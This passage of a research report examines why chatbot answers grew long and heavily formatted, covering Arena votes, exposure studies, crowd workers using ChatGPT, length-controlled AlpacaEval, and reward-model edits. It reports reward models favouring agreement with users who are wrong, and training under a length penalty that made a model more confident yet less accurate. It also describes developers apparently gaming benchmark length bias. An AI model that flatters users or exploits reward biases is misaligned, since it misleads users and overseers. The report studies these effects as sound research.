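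Choices between two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about the same share of decisive votes at the end of the period as at the start. Raters could still have come to like formatting more without changing that average. Any gains by heavily formatted models over plainer rivals would cancel out if the stronger model used more formatting in some pairs and less in others.

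The log records each answer's length, so researchers could already test whether the longer answer's advantage grew within these fixed pairs. They would need the answers' text to run the same test for headers and bullets.

It is unclear whether standards kept rising after August 2024. In Caoui's English-language battles, "both are bad" fell from 18.8% of votes in mid-2024 to 11.4% in mid-2025, but the later models were better, so they may have met a higher standard.

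### What repeated exposure does

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing whether exposure changes a style's appeal. They made Llama 3.1 70B warmer or cooler by adjusting its internal activity, then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

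After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cool ones had risen by about as much. Participants found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

If formatting works like warmth, part of its initial appeal should wear off, while any practical benefit should last. Formatting may well work differently, though, because warmth is a matter of tone and personality. Each participant also rated a single version instead of choosing between two, and someone who has got used to a style can still prefer it in a side-by-side comparison.

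Other studies found that exposure changed people's views of chatbots or of human company:

- In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found their chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. The groups changed alike, so a particular style is an unlikely cause.
- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief.
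- In the three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), exposure to a flattering chatbot made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding.

These results make a taste loop more plausible, but none of the participants compared layouts. No published study seems to have tested whether frequent and infrequent chatbot users vote differently on the same formatted and plain answers.

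*Trapped by Expectations* (2025) offers the nearest comparison, which is of reading time. Frequent ChatGPT users spent a median of 51 seconds on each answer, while people used to search engines spent 62. Faster readers may benefit more from headers and bold text, but the study didn't test this, and the groups may have differed in age, skill or patience.

The French votes allow a comparison over a much shorter period, the course of a conversation. An extra standard deviation of bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 7% higher odds after two or more. Voters may stop noticing bold text as a conversation goes on, or have more content to judge by. But Zilinskas and colleagues point out that users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have involved different kinds of people or questions.

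### Raters who use chatbots at work

Paid raters could bring chatbots' preferences into the data more directly, by asking a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) were the first to measure this, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts, and received 46 distinct summaries.

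They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT and summaries written by ChatGPT. It rated 21 of the workers' 46 new summaries as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 as at least 98% likely. From these counts, they estimated that workers used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries. Keystroke records supported the classifier, showing that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, all of which it had labelled as human-written.

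With so few summaries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. A month later, the same group tested 168 workers on another platform, Prolific, and got 33–35%. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* reports that in a third test, with 720 workers, those who said they often used ChatGPT were about 19 percentage points more likely to use a model for the task. Asking workers was not a reliable check, since only 11 of the 31 people whose summaries showed strong signs of model use, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, admitted it.

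Voting takes much less time than writing a summary, so raters may have less reason to cheat, unless they also have to read long answers or justify their votes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, concludes that little is known about how and when crowd workers use language models.

Some contractors who train OpenAI's AI still use AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several had lost their jobs for it. OpenAI has thousands of contractors, so a few dismissals don't show how common the practice is.

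Some developers let raters use language models on purpose. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, could use them to check facts and fill gaps in their knowledge. When the same pairs were labelled again, a language model working under human guidance agreed with the original human labels more often than people without such tools did. The gap was mainly on objective tasks, where a model can help verify the answer.

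The tools are riskier for questions of taste. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers' labels on subjective tasks moved towards a model's suggestions. The two people in *Judging the Judges* chose Markdown 57% of the time. If they had used a chatbot's choices for a fifth of their votes, and the chatbot chose Markdown 95% of the time, the recorded preference would have risen to about 65% even though neither person's taste had changed.

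### Familiarity may breed dislike

People who use chatbots a lot also learn to recognise their writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such users identify machine-written text very accurately without training. One of them recognised an essay by GPT-4o from its conclusion, which was full of phrases such as "beacon of hope and inspiration". If experienced readers see stock endings as a sign of machine writing, closing summaries may be among the first chatbot conventions to lose their appeal.

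Readers can recognise a style without disliking it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI writing with work by expert human writers. Readers with graduate training in creative writing had about a 69% chance of preferring the AI's text when a detector found few signs of AI, but only about 31% when it found many. Other college-educated readers showed little or no such penalty. Clichés explained about 16% of the trained readers' reaction. The readers were judging literary prose, where originality matters more than it does in practical instructions.

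Readers can become suspicious of a harmless feature, such as the em dash. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) describes it as an informal hallmark of AI text that prompts readers to ask who wrote it, but calls this an anecdote. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited AI drafts to match their own style removed only 23% of the em dashes, so their aversion was limited.

People may also dislike signs of AI in an essay or email that someone claims to have written, yet accept them in a chatbot's answer. Arena voters already know that machines wrote both answers, so headers don't reveal anything about who wrote them. People also sometimes become attached to a style they are used to. OpenAI, for example, brought back GPT-4o for users who missed its style.

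### A study that would decide the matter

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment on rising standards in which one group uses a stronger AI for a while and another uses a weaker one, then both rate the same saved answers. A test for a taste loop should instead give the two groups answers of equal quality in different styles.

Researchers could recruit people who rarely use chatbots and begin by having them vote blind on pairs of saved answers. Each pair would differ only in layout, only in padding, or only in whether the answer had a closing summary. Before the vote, independent readers would confirm that the padding added nothing useful.

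For the next month or two, participants would use an assistant for their own tasks. A random half would see its answers in the house style, and the rest in short plain paragraphs. Software should convert the layout after the model has written the answer, since telling the model to avoid formatting might also change the content. Software is more likely to change the content when it shortens an answer, so length may need a separate pair of groups.

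Everyone would then vote on new saved pairs of answers, with no sign of which layout their own assistant had used, and vote again a few months later to see whether any change lasted. They would also mark whether each answer was acceptable, because the Arena votes suggest that standards can change while choices between answers stay the same. Researchers would also need to record any use of other chatbots, because that use would make the groups more alike.

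People who had used the house style should vote for it more often than the others do if exposure creates the taste, and less often if exposure creates dislike. The difference between the groups would also give an estimate of c.

Such an experiment could detect a loop that is almost invisible in public votes, because it can show one group the house style all the time and the other group never. If c were 0.4 and the exposure lasted long enough to have its full effect, the first group would choose the house style 57% of the time and the second 47.5%. About 400 votes per group would usually be enough to detect that gap if every vote were independent. One person's votes tend to resemble each other, so the experiment would need more than that, but a trial the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues could probably still collect enough.

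## What happens when length and formatting stop being rewarded?

Researchers have tested the training explanation more directly by correcting the reward. If a bias in the reward produced long, formatted answers, removing it should make answers shorter and plainer without making them much worse, unless the extra words and structure were useful.

The assistant's existing habits complicate this test, because researchers usually start from assistants that have already gone through a developer's own preference training. Under the formula in the section on preference training, a reward that is neutral about length leaves the share of long answers unchanged, so an assistant that already wrote long answers 92% of the time would continue to do so. With β at 0.1, lowering that share to 50% would take a reward gap of −0.25, equivalent to raters choosing the short answer 56% of the time. A neutral reward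 should stop the style from becoming more common, but only a reward that favours brevity should reverse it.

### Correcting a benchmark

An early correction changed a test and left the models alone. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo then compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

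P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model gap + c × tanh(length gap / standard deviation) + instruction term)

The instruction term accounts for some questions being harder than others for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so a length difference of three standard deviations counts only about 1.3 times as much as a difference of one. Dubois and colleagues get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long. Arena's style control, introduced four months later, uses the same idea.

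They tested how easily a developer could game the score by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows some of the resulting win rates against the baseline.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, controlled | Standard, controlled | Detailed, controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
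| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14 points without the control and by less than two with it. For Mixtral, the control removed almost all of the effect of the instructions, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points from giving more detail, and GPT-4 Turbo still lost eight from being concise. Either the regression did not remove all of the judge's bias, or the longer answers contained something useful.

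The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human votes. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's scores had no style control at the time, so they included any preference voters had for length. The bias toward length was probably stronger in AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, than in the voters, because removing a bias equal to theirs should have made the two rankings less alike.

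Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues think the models' developers may have been exploiting the benchmark's length bias. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29% to 40%.

Developers can also game a length control. A developer could shorten a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length and raises the model's adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues therefore made it harder for the length coefficient to grow large, so the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

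### Editing the reward model

To change the reward that an assistant trains on, researchers have to alter the reward model rather than correct a benchmark. *One Bias After Another* describes a simple way to do this. A reward model internally represents each answer as a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for verbose correct maths solutions and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of verbosity. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lay along that direction.

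In DeBERTa, the older model that strongly favoured length, the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The newer models tended to penalise verbose solutions after training on data curated against length bias, so they needed the opposite correction. In one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, the edit raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Across five reward models, the edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of choosing the better answer, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

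The same technique reduced the penalty on hedging without lowering average accuracy. Before the edit, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". After the edit, each reward model scored the direct answer higher on questions it could rank correctly and the hedged answer higher on questions it got wrong.

Two other biases were harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored agreement with the user higher 24–63% of the time, even on questions where they could otherwise rank the answers correctly. The researchers could not reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Rewards also correlated with how closely an answer's wording matched what a particular language model would be likely to write. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2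 to 0.4 for some models. A developer could therefore take length out of the reward and still train an assistant to write more like another model.

### Training on a corrected reward

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited only the reward model's last step, which converts its activity into a score. They made a separate edit for each of seven features, including length, formatting, hedging and emoji, and made each edit as strong as they could without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For each new set of answers, they combined up to four of these edits, chosen without looking at people's votes.

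One of their tests, Arena-StyleConflict, consists of 1,000 pairs of answers from Arena in which people preferred the shorter one. The losing answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much Markdown. Five reward models agreed with the voters in only 32.8% of these pairs on average, which is much worse than guessing. After the edits, they agreed in 50.8%. A model based on Mistral 7B improved the most, from 20.3% to 56.1%.

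The 18-point gain is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues tested only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The edits may also have caused new mistakes on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, which the test leaves out. The two-point limit restricts only the average loss over ordinary pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained two small assistants with the original Mistral-based reward model and with the edited one, then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers from 1 to 10.

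| Assistant | Reward | Average words | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 291 | 4.01 |

The original reward added 57 words to Qwen's answers and the edited one added 11, so about four-fifths of the growth disappeared while the quality rating went up. The edited reward made Llama's answers slightly shorter than before training, with the same quality as under the original reward. The training explanation predicts these results, and they agree with those from the rescaled reward, which improved Qwen3-8B's answers without lengthening them. In both experiments, though, a model judged the quality.

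*RM-Bench* (2024) offers weaker support. It compared existing reward models and found that those better at choosing a concise correct answer over a verbose wrong one had produced assistants with less length bias. This is a correlation across only four reward models, which could differ in many other ways.

### What happens to bold text

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, searched two reward models for neurons whose activity tracked any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the wording of the question. They then held those neurons at their median values while each model scored answers. This required no retraining and changed fewer than 2% of each model's neurons.

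They compared this with a plain length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per character from the reward. Each version of the reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, trained on those pairs with DPO. The table shows how much this training changed its answers.

| Reward model | Correction | Length | Bold text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
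| GRM | None | +16% | +43% |
| GRM | Neurons held at median | +14% | +36% |
| GRM | Length penalty | −10% | +23% |
| FsfairX | None | +22% | +26% |
| FsfairX | Neurons held at median | +22% | +24% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | +2% | +3% |

Holding the neurons steady did not lower the reward models' overall accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench2, but it hardly affected their style bias. In FsfairX, the edit covered less than 0.1% of the neurons, and the model picked the longer answer in 63% of pairs both before and after. Because the bias remained, this result does not count against the training explanation.

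The length penalty stopped answers from getting longer. With FsfairX, it also prevented nearly all of the increase in bold text, which it did not target. Longer answers have more room for bold phrases, so rewarding length can also increase formatting. GRM seems to have rewarded bold text independently of length, since Gemma used 23% more of it even as its answers got shorter.

Whether the penalty made Gemma's answers worse depends on the measure. Its ordinary AlpacaEval win rate fell from 57% to 50% with GRM and from 59% to 55% with FsfairX, which Shinoda and colleagues count as a loss. The judge behind that win rate is known to favour longer answers, so a fall is expected when answers get shorter. The length-controlled win rate rose by about three and six points. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded each answer out of 10, the penalty lowered one score from 8.01 to 7.84 and raised the other from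 8.07 to 8.16.

The penalty also raised FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 89.7%. Accuracy fell 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer and rose 7.2 points on pairs where it was shorter.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A correction can also replace one bad habit with another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times and tested the model on open-ended trivia and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The model also stated how likely each of its trivia answers was to be right.

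| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | Trivia accuracy | Stated confidence | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 192 | 56% | 81% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

With the largest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, but the model's accuracy on trivia questions was 15 percentage points lower. The model also became more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably which answers were correct. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have thought the penalty had done no harm.

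Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging. Hedges add length, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower anyway, so dropping hedges raises a model's reward in two ways. They did not test this directly, and it would explain the higher confidence better than it would explain the wrong answers. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since accuracy under the largest penalty could plausibly be from 29% to 52%.

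The result still weakens the claim that answers lose nothing by being shorter. Liu and colleagues had a model judge rate overall quality, and that rating might not reflect a similar loss of factual accuracy. The form of the penalty may also matter. This one deducted the same amount per token for every question, whereas the rescaled reward on Qwen3-8B compared each answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt.

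Without a penalty, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens. That may be because Skywork had curated its data against length bias, in which case there was little left to correct. But the researchers also cut answers off at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for them to get longer.

Rewarding brevity might also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

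### Corrections that pass the wrong test

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two published corrections for length, using five reward models that each selected the best of 64 answers to every prompt. One correction was the edit from *One Bias After Another*, which some of the same researchers had developed. The other was a calibration method that estimates how reward rises with length across a collection of answers and subtracts that trend.

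The calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The second result matters more because reward models are used to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, one Skywork model went from a mild preference for longer answers (+0.07) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.14).

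The two measures can differ because some prompts produce answers that are both longer and more highly rewarded. Subtracting the trend across prompts can then penalise length too much among answers to the same prompt.

On maths problems, the calibration lowered the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 61.2%, with a fall of 3.6 points for one reward model. The edit from *One Bias After Another* raised it to 62.8%. On open-ended prompts, the edit improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models but worsened it for the fifth.

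Many published corrections could have similar hidden problems. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies and found that none reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show this, because the same corrected reward can improve one starting assistant and harm another. A developer has to use the corrected reward to train an assistant or select answers, then measure the accuracy of the new answers and features such as confidence and flattery.

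### What developers changed

Developers have already curated preference data and written instructions against the style, such as Anthropic's request for minimal formatting and OpenAI's advice to format "judiciously". More recently, OpenAI has let users choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025), the company announced these settings on 19 December 2025, after some users had complained about the tone of GPT-5.2.

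OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the settings with a request for job interview tips. With more Markdown, the example answer is a checklist of about 30 words, with entries such as "Practice: common questions out loud". With less, it is a paragraph of about 39 words, longer partly because it explains why the applicant should research the company. Less formatting need not mean a shorter answer, and none of the four settings controls length directly.

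The settings do not show which style most users prefer. OpenAI lets users choose "less" or "more", which makes sense if tastes are divided, as they were among the Community Alignment annotators. Counts of each choice would be useful evidence about taste, because users choose for their own conversations instead of judging a single pair of answers. The counts would still leave out the many people who never open the settings.

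A setting also affects only the answers shown to the person who chose it. If OpenAI keeps the same default and trains on the same kinds of votes, most users will still get the style those votes favour.

### Has the house style receded?

Answers have grown longer overall. In Caoui's Arena data, the average answer grew by about three-quarters between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and *Beyond "AI Language"* describes a further sharp rise in word counts among models from 2026. The later rise came after Arena made style control its default in May 2025, so removing the credit for length from the best-known ranking was not enough to reverse the trend.

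Even so, the ranking may have influenced length. Developers' own raters and reward models may still score longer answers higher, and even a reward that is neutral about length would leave an existing habit of long answers in place. Newer assistants may also have more to include, particularly when people bring them harder problems.

The evidence on formatting is older. Answers in Caoui's data grew longer between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the number of bold passages rose even faster, so the formatting became denser. The data end before OpenAI introduced its settings and before Anthropic wrote its prompts for the Fable models. The mix of models and questions on Arena also changed over that year.

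Researchers could check whether formatting has declined since then by sending the same everyday questions to successive versions of each assistant and counting headers, list items and bold phrases per 1,000 words. They would need to use the companies' own apps with default settings, because a model reached through an API may not receive the formatting instructions that the app adds.
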